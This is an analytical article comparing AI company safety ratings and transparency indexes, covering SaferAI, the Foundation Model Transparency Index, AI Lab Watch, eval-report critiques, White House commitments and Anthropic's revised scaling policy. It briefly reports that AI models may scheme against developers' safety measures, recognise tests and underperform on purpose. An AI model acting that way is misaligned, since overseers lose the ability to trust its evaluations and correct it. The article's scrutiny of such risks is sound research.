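G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The paper discloses this several times, but it describes the same scoring process for G42 as for every other company.

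SaferAI's help could have raised G42's score even without favouritism, because people who know the criteria will naturally suggest text that meets them. G42 has the highest score of any company for its management risk committee, its external audits and its description of how secure a model must be at each level of capability. The help may well have improved G42's framework too, since SaferAI presumably believes in its own criteria. But third place is weak evidence that G42 manages risk better than Google DeepMind, because G42 had help from the organisation that wrote the criteria. SaferAI could have asked outsiders to score this one framework, or left it out of the ranking and published its scores separately.

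SaferAI's funding is a less direct concern. Chow named its main funders as Founders Pledge, a non-profit, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and was an early investor in Anthropic, which both SaferAI and the institute rank first. Readers who suspect bias can check SaferAI's scores for Anthropic line by line, but not the company's grades in the institute's AI Safety Index.

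### Why raters disagree about Meta

Raters that look at more than frameworks put Meta well behind Google DeepMind.

| Rating | What it covers | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Safety framework only | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | Many kinds of safety practice | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Six domains | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| Its safety frameworks domain, Winter 2025 | Safety framework | C+ | D+ |
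| Its safety frameworks domain, July 2026 | Safety framework | C | C- |

Google DeepMind's 20% on both of the first two ratings is a coincidence, because the two scales are unrelated. Stelling and colleagues attribute the different rankings to what each rater counts. Other raters give credit for safety research and for the reports companies publish with their models. SaferAI counts neither, so Google DeepMind gets no credit for work its own framework doesn't mention.

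Meta's strong showing comes from three subjects. It scores 41% to Google DeepMind's 13% on modelling how harm could occur, because its framework sets out concrete scenarios, and so gains 2.8 points on Google DeepMind in the overall score. It gains another 1.6 points for setting a risk tolerance and 0.7 for watching for new risks after release. Google DeepMind makes up about half of this total by covering a wider range of known risks, and most of the rest through small leads elsewhere.

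The weights also affect SaferAI's ranking. SaferAI notes that Meta's framework does not mention loss of control, while Google DeepMind's is the only one to set capability levels for misalignment. But the criteria specifically about safeguards against loss of control make up only about 5% of the total. Someone who considers loss of control the greatest danger from AI would rank Google DeepMind's framework above Meta's, reversing SaferAI's order, even if they agreed with every score.

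SaferAI's comparison is more relevant to a regulator who wants to hold a company to its word, because specific commitments are easier to enforce. The broader ratings are probably a better guide to which company is safer, since they include research and testing that a company has already done. Meta's one-point lead wouldn't be strong evidence on either question.

### Two ratings from the same evidence

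The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and SaferAI rank companies' safety frameworks in nearly the same order. Among the five companies both scored, the Index's July 2026 framework grades put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. SaferAI's order is the same except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places.

This agreement offers little reassurance, because the institute's reviewers graded this domain from SaferAI's indicators and evidence. If SaferAI's staff overlooked a passage or misread a hedge, the reviewers could easily repeat the mistake. Subjects that SaferAI left out of its criteria are also likely to be missing from what the reviewers saw. Readers may not realise how closely the two are connected, because the Future of Life Institute's newsletter issue *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* presented the institute's index and SaferAI's ratings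 as separate items.

The disagreement about Meta and Google DeepMind may therefore be more informative than the agreement about the other companies. The institute's reviewers had SaferAI's evidence and still put Google DeepMind ahead, so they must have weighed some of it differently or drawn on other knowledge of the companies. They also graded later texts, which may explain why the gap between the two companies shrank from a full grade in Winter 2025 to a third of a grade in July 2026. Meta published its new framework between those dates.

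## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: scoring disclosure itself

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is less easily mistaken for a measure of what companies do than SaferAI's percentages are. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT count how many facts a developer makes public about its main foundation model, a large general-purpose model of the kind behind ChatGPT, and call the total a transparency score. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the paper that launched the project, says the aim is to encourage developers to share more information. If a company gains points by publishing more, the index is working as intended. Its three editions also provide some of the best evidence on how AI companies react when their disclosure is graded.

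### One hundred yes-or-no questions

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company controls that use.

"Data size" is a simple example. The scoring notes in Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources* require a figure to one significant digit in a suitable unit, such as words or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), and a breakdown by type of data. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs met every requirement by reporting a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens for a text-only model. In 2025 it gave no figure for its next model and got no point. The quality of the data doesn't affect the score, so a developer with a trillion tokens of pirated books could earn the same point by stating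 the number.

Two researchers score every company on every indicator separately and then settle their differences. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions in 2025. Corrected for chance, their agreement was just under 0.8, compared with 0.08 for individual NIH grant reviewers on a similar scale. Reviewers evidently agree much more easily on published facts than on the merits of a proposal.

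Companies then see their scores and can contest them. In 2025 this phase raised scores by an average of 9.71 points, and it raised AI21's by 19. A gap of a few points between two companies may therefore depend on how much effort each put into its reply.

### Credit for practices that don't exist

A company can also earn points by disclosing that it does not do something. Seven of the original indicators covered disclosure about data labour, the work of people who write or label training data, including details such as their wages and location. The average score on these seven rose from 17% in 2023 to 50% in 2024. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the rise to three developers that use no data labour from outside their own organisations. Without those three, the 2024 average would have been 36%.

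The 14 developers together earned 50% of the 98 points available for data labour, or 49. Eleven of them earned 36% of their 77 points, or 28. The other three earned the remaining 21, so the statement gave each of them the full seven points. By comparison, Meta's total score rose by six points that year.

The credit is reasonable in a transparency index, because the disclosure is useful to anyone worried about underpaid workers. It would make less sense in a safety index. OpenAI's only new disclosure in 2024 was that it had withdrawn its tool for recognising AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, which implied that it could not detect text from GPT-4. This raised its score from 48 to 49, the same increase it would have received for describing a tool that worked.

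In the first two editions, a developer could earn a point by stating explicitly that it did not share information on a subject. Refusing to disclose no longer seems to earn credit by itself. In 2025, Anthropic gave the same reply about proprietary information on 27 indicators, and Google and Amazon each acknowledged withholding information on about 30. But a developer can still get credit for information it lacks if it names the supplier that holds it, and generally also when a contract forbids disclosure, if it is clear about the contract.

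### Why scores rose in 2024

In October 2023 the researchers scored ten developers on 100 indicators, using information they found on the internet, and the average score was 37. Seven months later they scored 14 developers on the same indicators but asked each one to submit a report, and the average was 58.

The developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the rise. Some of these disclosures were substantial. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, emitting 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI21 published its first model card, a standard summary of what a model is and how it performs.

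The rest of the rise is harder to attribute. Some of it may reflect published information that the researchers overlooked in 2023. When Wan and colleagues tested an AI search agent on six companies in 2025, it found relevant material that the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company, though it missed material on eight. The 2024 average also covers only developers that volunteered. Five of the 19 invited did not, including Cohere and Inflection, which had received scores in 2023.

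Bad scores in 2023 probably didn't push companies to disclose more. If they had, the eight developers scored in both years should have been well ahead of the six newcomers in 2024, but they led by only about one point. Bommasani and colleagues took the idea for this comparison from an audit of face recognition systems, in which three companies audited before had reduced the gaps in accuracy between demographic groups, while two newly audited companies still had large ones. At least half of the index's newcomers had released their models' weights, and developers that do so tend to score higher, so the small lead may understate the effect of earlier grading. Still, asking companies for information seems to have mattered more than having graded them before.

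### Why scores fell in 2025

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 in the index's second edition to about 41 in the third. Most of that drop is due to changes in which companies the researchers scored. Nine companies appear in both editions, and comparing their scores separates the effect of those changes from the decline in individual companies' scores.

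| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 57.9 |
| The nine scored again in 2025, using their 2024 scores | 55.3 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49.2 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 40.7 |

Five developers with an average score of 63 left the index, and four with an average score of 22 joined it. These changes account for about 11 points of the 17-point drop. The nine companies that stayed lost only six points on average.

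Even those six points may not represent a loss of transparency, because the researchers had replaced most of the questions. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones, and only nine stayed the same. Many became stricter. In 2024 a developer could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as generating text, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The average score on capabilities fell from 89% to 40%, and much of that drop must be due to the stricter criteria. Some overall scores still rose, with IBM going from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72.

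The procedure changed too. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Mistral and Anthropic did not in 2025, so the researchers compiled reports for them. The drop in Mistral's score from 55 to 18 is therefore poor evidence of growing secrecy, also because its 2024 report covered a model with open weights and its 2025 report covered a closed model.

Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is more convincing evidence of growing secrecy. Meta wrote its own report for the index both times, and it published no technical report for Llama 4, the model scored in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft as its provider of computing power, as it had in 2024, and AI21 stopped reporting its energy use and carbon emissions. Wan and colleagues give several such examples but don't tally the gains and losses on the unchanged indicators. Some companies have clearly become more secretive, but by much less than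 a 17-point drop suggests.

Participation has also fallen. Fourteen of 19 developers submitted reports in 2024, but only seven of 23 did in 2025. One company told the researchers that its team was too busy. Any index that depends on companies' cooperation has this weakness, because they can stop cooperating without obvious consequences.

There does not seem to be a 2026 edition yet. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest in July 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2026) is the journal version of the same study. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and regulators could begin to penalise violations in August 2026. Three rounds of grading did not raise scores on training data, but Wan and colleagues expect the law to do so,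 and the next edition should show whether it does.

### Who scored well in 2025

The last column of this table counts points on 22 safety indicators, which cover a model's risks, its built-in safeguards, the safeguards for products that use it, and monitoring after release. The list of who prepared each report comes from Stanford CRFM (2025).

| Company | Total score | Report prepared by | Safety points (of 22) |
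|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company | 21 |
| Writer | 72 | Company | 15 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company | 16 |
| Anthropic | 46 | Researchers | 16 |
| Google | 41 | Company | 11 |
| Amazon | 39 | Company | 14 |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Researchers | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | Company | 7 |
| Alibaba | 26 | Researchers | 2 |
| Mistral | 18 | Researchers | 8 |
| Midjourney | 14 | Researchers | 2 |
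| xAI | 14 | Researchers | 2 |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. It earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model and disclosed six things that no other company did, including enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. Every company missed two of the five points that IBM missed, because none reported how far its test questions overlapped with its training data or published enough for outsiders to reproduce its tests of safeguards. The Stanford institute that houses the index has partnerships with both IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say it did not affect the scores, and Google's score of 41 shows no sign of favouritism.

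xAI and Midjourney did even worse than 14 suggests. Every company earned four of the points, for publishing terms of use, a log of changes, and rules on who may use the model and for what. Neither company earned anything for disclosing how it acquired its training data or what risks its model poses.

The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which may want to know what they are building on. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that customers' questions had led them to take part. But one company declined in 2025, saying that this kind of transparency does not suit firms that sell to enterprises.

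Five of the largest developers, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, scored in the middle, from 31 to 46. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose.

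This explanation is plausible but untested. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored about as well as Meta without belonging to the forum or writing reports. The five companies also have more specific reasons for secrecy. They do worst on data and computing power, where disclosure could help a rival or a plaintiff in a copyright case, and better on usage policies, which they can reveal with little risk. Meta's results also don't closely resemble those of any of the others, although Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators.

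Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the rest. Part of the gap exists because the researchers could only find what was already public, while a company could add new facts. Companies that agree to write a report may also be more open to begin with. To separate the two effects, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as released code or terms of use. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the one in total scores, so most of the advantage probably comes from writing the report.

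### The 2023 critique

In the month the index first appeared, Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron published a critique on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models. They argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product and mislabels this as transparency. They compared this to calling a gun maker more transparent because it hands out pamphlets about firearm injuries.

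GPT-4 was the critics' best example. OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it built the model, but GPT-4 received half the points for training methods and basic facts about the model, and 48 out of 100 overall. The critics wrote that it deserved zero by the research community's standards. The index's creators had told them that releasing a model's weights helps a developer on six indicators, but the critics found that GPT-4 had earned five of those six while its weights were secret. By the critics' count, releasing both the weights and the training data was worth only three points.

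The critics also accused the index of bias against open research. BLOOM-Z, an open multilingual model built by a large research collaboration, scored 53. It lost points on subjects such as users' data and market sectors, which its makers could not track because anyone can download the model for free. The authors replied that they would give points to a developer for disclosing that it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unfair to expect researchers to deny everything that someone might suspect.

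Their last major objection was that the index is "mostly pay-to-win", because a large company could hire staff to write something about every indicator and a small research group could not. Lambert (2023) went further in his newsletter version, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, saying that adopting the index as regulation would be a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the industry they are meant to control.

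The critics disclosed that they had all worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, which gave them an interest in the outcome. Their corrected score for the model also fell from 87% to 85% between the two versions, which suggests that their own scoring involved some judgement.

### How the objections have held up

The 2025 redesign addresses the complaint about GPT-4 fairly well. OpenAI's o3 got no points for basic model information, the properties of its training data or computing power. The researchers now also require published code and prompts before they count a test as reproducible by outsiders. The redesign addresses another of the critics' complaints too, because developers that rent computing power no longer lose points for energy data they don't have, provided they name the supplier. Lambert was one of three outsiders who reviewed the new indicators.

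The objection about weights still stands. In the new list, open weights, access to the training data, and the ability to replicate that data earn one point each, so the total is still three.

Research projects no longer lose points for questions that don't apply to them, but only because the 2025 edition covers companies alone. The 2024 edition kept the indicators unchanged, and the highest score, 85, went to StarCoder, an open model from a collaboration that included Hugging Face. So the indicators did not prevent an open project from scoring highest once its developers wrote their own report. BLOOM-Z's low score may have been due more to the researchers' search than to the indicators, since the critics found that the researchers had overlooked facts in the project's papers.

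The evidence on pay-to-win is mixed. Companies do gain points when their staff write a report and contest scores, and IBM's entries closely follow the format of the researchers' example answers. But large companies have not benefited most, contrary to the critics' prediction. Google, Amazon and Meta can easily afford the staff and scored between 31 and 41, while the much smaller Writer and AI21 scored 72 and 66. Staff can describe a policy quickly, but they can't earn the point for training data unless the company is willing to reveal it.

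### What a high score reveals about safety

Most of the indicators have little to do with preventing harm, and those that do rarely depend on how safe the model is. For example, IBM earned the point for risk evaluation by publishing its model's scores on a test of harmful content. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, where higher is better, but IBM would have earned the same point if they had been 0.2.

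IBM also has less to hide than the largest developers. It put the model's total cost at $10 million and disclosed every fact about computing power that the index covers. Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power reveal the least about it. If danger grows with a model's scale, the index has the least information about the most dangerous models.

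A total score can also mislead readers about safety disclosure. OpenAI ranks seventh overall but has 17 of the 22 safety points, more than any company except IBM. Its total is low because it discloses little about its data and computing power. DeepSeek has nearly the same total but only two safety points. Anyone using the index to learn about safety should therefore look at the scores for each subject rather than the total.

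Eight of the companies also appear in the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, and the two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.79 (1 would mean an identical order). Companies that take safety seriously may also be more open. But panel members who have to judge companies from documents would produce a similar ranking even if openness and safety were unrelated. With only eight companies and no independent measure of safety, the correlation isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

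Disclosure can still help safety indirectly. Sixteen AI companies had promised the White House that they would protect their models' weights from theft, but an earlier study found that 11 of them had published nothing about how. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index described their security measures, some for the first time because the index's researchers had asked. Outsiders can now examine these statements, though they still have to take the companies' word that the measures exist.

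### When disclosure has a cost

Companies gave the researchers several reasons for not disclosing information. Some feared lawsuits or the loss of trade secrets, while others did not have the information or would have needed lawyers, engineers and executives to agree before releasing it. Google also cited safety, arguing that details of its training data could help someone plant harmful material in it, and that figures on computing power could help both competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models. The same secrecy protects Google's profits, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of this concern is about safety.

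Wan and colleagues believe that a company can describe its defences against theft in enough detail to earn a point with little or no loss of security. Anthropic and Google, which cite security when they withhold other information, both earned that point.

The indicator on reproducible risk tests is harder to defend. To meet it, a company has to publish its code and prompts, and only IBM did. This is good scientific practice for a test of bias, but if the test is whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the published prompts might be dangerous, and any developer could train a model to do well on them.

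Open weights also carry a risk that the index does not count. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. A company that releases its weights therefore gains a point on this index but may lose credit in the AI Safety Index.

Admitting a risk can also expose a company to lawsuits. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, which also serve as advertising, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at launch. One point on the index is a weak incentive to publish risk tests when a company's lawyers are worried about what the results would show.

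Companies could reduce some of these drawbacks by giving sensitive details only to governments or business customers. The index gives no credit for this because it counts only public information. Bommasani and colleagues recognise that rewarding private disclosure could encourage more of it, but they would have to rely on the company's or the recipient's word for what was shared, whereas they can verify public information themselves.

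## Checking published claims and promises against conduct

SaferAI and the Foundation Model Transparency Index both take a company's statements at face value. Other raters have tried to check whether a company's published evidence supports its safety claims, or whether the company kept its promises. They also work from public documents, so they can catch a false claim only if it conflicts with something the company has published.

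### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch on his own. He writes on the site that he is worried about powerful future AI causing an existential catastrophe. He listed actions that AI companies could take to make a catastrophe less likely and collected public information on whether they had taken them. He then scored the companies in percentages, weighting each category by its current importance for safety and by how informative the evidence was. AI Lab Watch (2025) showed scores for seven companies in July of that year.

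| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Best of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 28% |
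| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 1% |
| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% |

Scheming means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims while working around their safety measures to gain power. Extreme security means protecting a model's weights even from the most capable state agencies. Scheming, extreme security and misuse together count for 45% of the overall grade, and no company scores above 12% in any of them. A company that matched the best score in every category would get only 29% overall. The grades are therefore low mostly because hardly any company has taken certain precautions, some of which are meant for more dangerous models than companies had at the time.

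Weighting all seven categories equally would change the ranking only by bringing xAI level with Meta. Anthropic would score 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. Stein-Perlman's view of the danger affects the results more through his choice of categories than through their weights. None of the seven covers privacy, discrimination or everyday harm to users, which make up much of the current harms domain in the AI Safety Index.

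Stein-Perlman wrote on the site, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", and called the scores and weights largely judgement calls. When he announced a redesigned version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic asked why the site displayed so many numbers if its author didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing, and that more cautious alternatives would not convey the same information. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and got no reply.

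With a single judge instead of a panel, differences between companies' scores can't be due to different reviewers. But no one else's grades offset the judge's mistakes. Readers could at least click on any score to see the reasons behind it.

### Whether test reports support their conclusions

Stein-Perlman also started a second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, to examine companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. AI Lab Watch's announcement described it as nearly the only analysis of its kind. He summarized his findings in the title of a June 2025 AI Lab Watch post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

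A test result doesn't show that a model is safe unless the company also explains which results would have shown that it was dangerous, and why. OpenAI's report on its o3 model lacks this explanation. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help with making known biological threats, which is its threshold for high risk. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and concluded that o3 had not yet crossed that threshold.

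On the first test, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as nearing saturation, the point at which scores no longer separate strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. The four scores alone would have made o3 look dangerous. OpenAI didn't explain how it got from these results to its conclusion, or what result would have changed that conclusion.

OpenAI may still have been right, because a model can beat experts on written questions and be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic (2026) described the same difficulty with its own models. They pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous. Stein-Perlman's complaint about o3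 holds even if OpenAI's conclusion was correct, because outsiders had no way to tell.

His other main criticism concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do in a test. Google DeepMind gave its model one attempt at its only test of AI research ability and first reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. Anthropic had once planned to allow ten attempts per task, reasoning that developers can probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Such a model would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), so the number of attempts can determine whether a model appears harmless.

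Test results also depend on the tester's skill. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured scores of 0.21 for its Sonnet 3.6 model and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR, an outside evaluator, had measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models, though Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. On one set of Meta's cybersecurity tests, other researchers raised the model's score from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that this model had no dangerous cyber capabilities, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its reasoning was bad.

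He admits that he cherry-picked the examples of poor elicitation, because public information doesn't allow a systematic comparison. The examples show that reported scores can be far too low, but not how often this happens. His objection to the missing explanations is better supported, since anyone can check whether a report contains one.

Comparing two successive reports from a company can also reveal a change that neither shows alone. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered one biology benchmark valid for ruling out danger. Its report on Claude 4 didn't mention that judgement and simply said that the models scored below the threshold.

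*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares companies' reports on chemical and biological tests with the STREAM reporting standard, and recommends more openness where reporting remains limited. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that alignment tests are less reliable than developers claim. Models can probably tell that someone is testing them, and they might underperform on purpose.

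Stein-Perlman's work had little visible effect on the companies. xAI did not respond to his harsh critique of its safety framework, according to his note on *AI Lab Watch*, Reletter's directory page for his newsletter. Companies did change what they said about biological risk. In a follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, so safety depended on their safeguards. But the models had also become more capable, and Anthropic had switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025, before his June post.

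In September 2025 Stein-Perlman added a notice to AI Lab Watch saying he was no longer maintaining it and might return to it or hand it over to someone else. He gave no reason. An index that one person runs can end whenever that person moves on, and its last scores stay online while the companies keep changing.

### Eight promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies made the same eight voluntary commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept them. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators taken word for word from the original text. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

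Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed on 75.6% of the pairs. About half the final scores are ones and half are zeros, so two people guessing at those rates would agree half the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was roughly 0.5, compared with just under 0.8 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the wording of the commitments, some as broad as "protecting children", and to uneven detail in the companies' documents.

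OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed ten months or more after the others, came last with 13%. The average score was just over 50%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
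| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Testing by people who try to make the model misbehave | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% or 17% |

Wang and colleagues give two average scores for protecting model weights, 22.9% and 16.7%, because they score Palantir differently in two places. The detailed results give Palantir full marks, which produces the higher average. Elsewhere, the paper lists Palantir among eleven companies with zero, which produces the lower one. Palantir's published overall score of 36.7% is 11 points out of 30, but its detailed results add up to 14, so the overall score must have been calculated with the zero. Protecting model weights is the weakest area under either average.

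Silence is also hard to interpret in this area. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and it accounts for seven of the 30 indicators. A company could have kept the other seven commitments in full, published nothing about them, and scored zero on up to 23 indicators. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that for every indicator on model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

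A zero therefore reflects what a company has documented. OpenAI, for example, got no point for empowering its trust and safety teams because the researchers found no document showing that such a team had enough resources or authority, though its teams may have had both. Only Google and Inflection met that standard.

In other cases the method is too generous. The watermarking commitment applies to audio and images, and only eight of the companies make models that produce them, but the rest still got full marks. The commitment's four points make up 13% of the total, as much as Apple earned on the whole test. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection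 of child sexual exploitation.

Checking companies' claims against a fixed text exposed some that a trusting reader would have accepted. Salesforce said it had kept the promise to reward outsiders who find flaws, but it got no point because it didn't say that its reward programme covered AI systems. Meta said it had met its commitment to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers counted that as public reporting instead, because the commitment was about sharing with governments and other companies.

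The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may keep more of their promises, or they may just publish more. The scores also can't show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a report, perhaps after six months, on what each company changed.

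### Grok 4 and the missing report

xAI had promised in a draft safety framework to publish the results of its safety evaluations. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without them, as Stelling and colleagues noted, and published a short model card the following month. No close reading of vague wording was necessary to see that something was missing, because the public had the model and not the report.

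The delay mattered because, by the time of Stein-Perlman's follow-up, xAI was one of the four companies saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Users had access to Grok 4 for weeks before outsiders could read xAI's assessment of the model's risks. A yes/no indicator for test reports should include a deadline, because a rater who asked only whether a report existed would have recorded a broken promise in July and a kept one in September.

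### The retreat from pledges to pause

It is harder to judge a company that changes a promise than one that breaks it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's 2023 statement that its policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic replaced that pledge in February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, but the company adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

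The old pledge had been weaker than many people thought. GovAI's analysis traces an escape clause through the earlier versions.

| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the planned safeguards |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
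| February 2026 | In most cases, as long as it keeps its existing level of protection |

Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if every close competitor can make a strong case that its own risks are contained. In the first case a delay would do Anthropic little harm, and in the second its rivals are being careful too. The promise doesn't cover a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

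Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, they would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also says that its danger thresholds turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that it might be unable to build some of the planned safeguards alone. It cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state agencies "currently not possible".

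GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a serious flaw in any promise that depends on the company's own tests, because outsiders can put less trust in a negative result when a positive one would do the company more harm.

Their first reaction to the change was negative, but they ended up fairly sympathetic. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they would rather the company state its limits honestly than make a promise it won't keep. They also welcome the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess overall risk every three to six months and explain why it is going ahead. But they object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it could have made more promises without conditions, such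 as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Others were harsher, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which reports that many close observers consider the change a broken commitment and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless.

The argument about careless rivals supports making a pledge conditional from the start, but it is less convincing as an excuse for letting people believe for more than two years that the pledge was firm. According to GovAI's analysis, Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

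Other companies had used this argument before Anthropic. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would achieve little if only one company adopted them. Two months later, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta replaced its framework in April 2026. Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused all four companies of "moving the goalposts". However, only Google DeepMind's grade for safety frameworks fell in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

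### Whether scoring promises encourages bold ones

Early ratings rewarded companies for making promises. In the 2023 review of company policies by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, Anthropic did particularly well on planning for more capable models because it alone had published a policy on the subject. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft lost most of their marks there. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months. Anthropic credits its own example for this, but the bad marks and the government summit that prompted the review may also have contributed.

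A company's incentive to make a bold promise depends on how the index treats companies that later drop one. Suppose the promise earns *b* points, and the company expects to abandon it with probability *q*. Abandoning it would lose those *b* points and incur a penalty of *c* more. The promise adds *b* to the company's score before it decides whether to keep the promise, and an expected (1 − *q*)*b* − *qc* afterward. If the company weights both periods equally, it benefits from making the promise when (2 − *q*)*b* is greater than *qc*.

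Anthropic's old pause commitment was worth about 1.6 points in SaferAI's rating, so *b* is about 1.6. SaferAI scores only the current text, so *c* is zero. A company rated this way gains from making a promise even if it is certain to withdraw it later, because after withdrawing it the company is no worse off than one that never promised anything.

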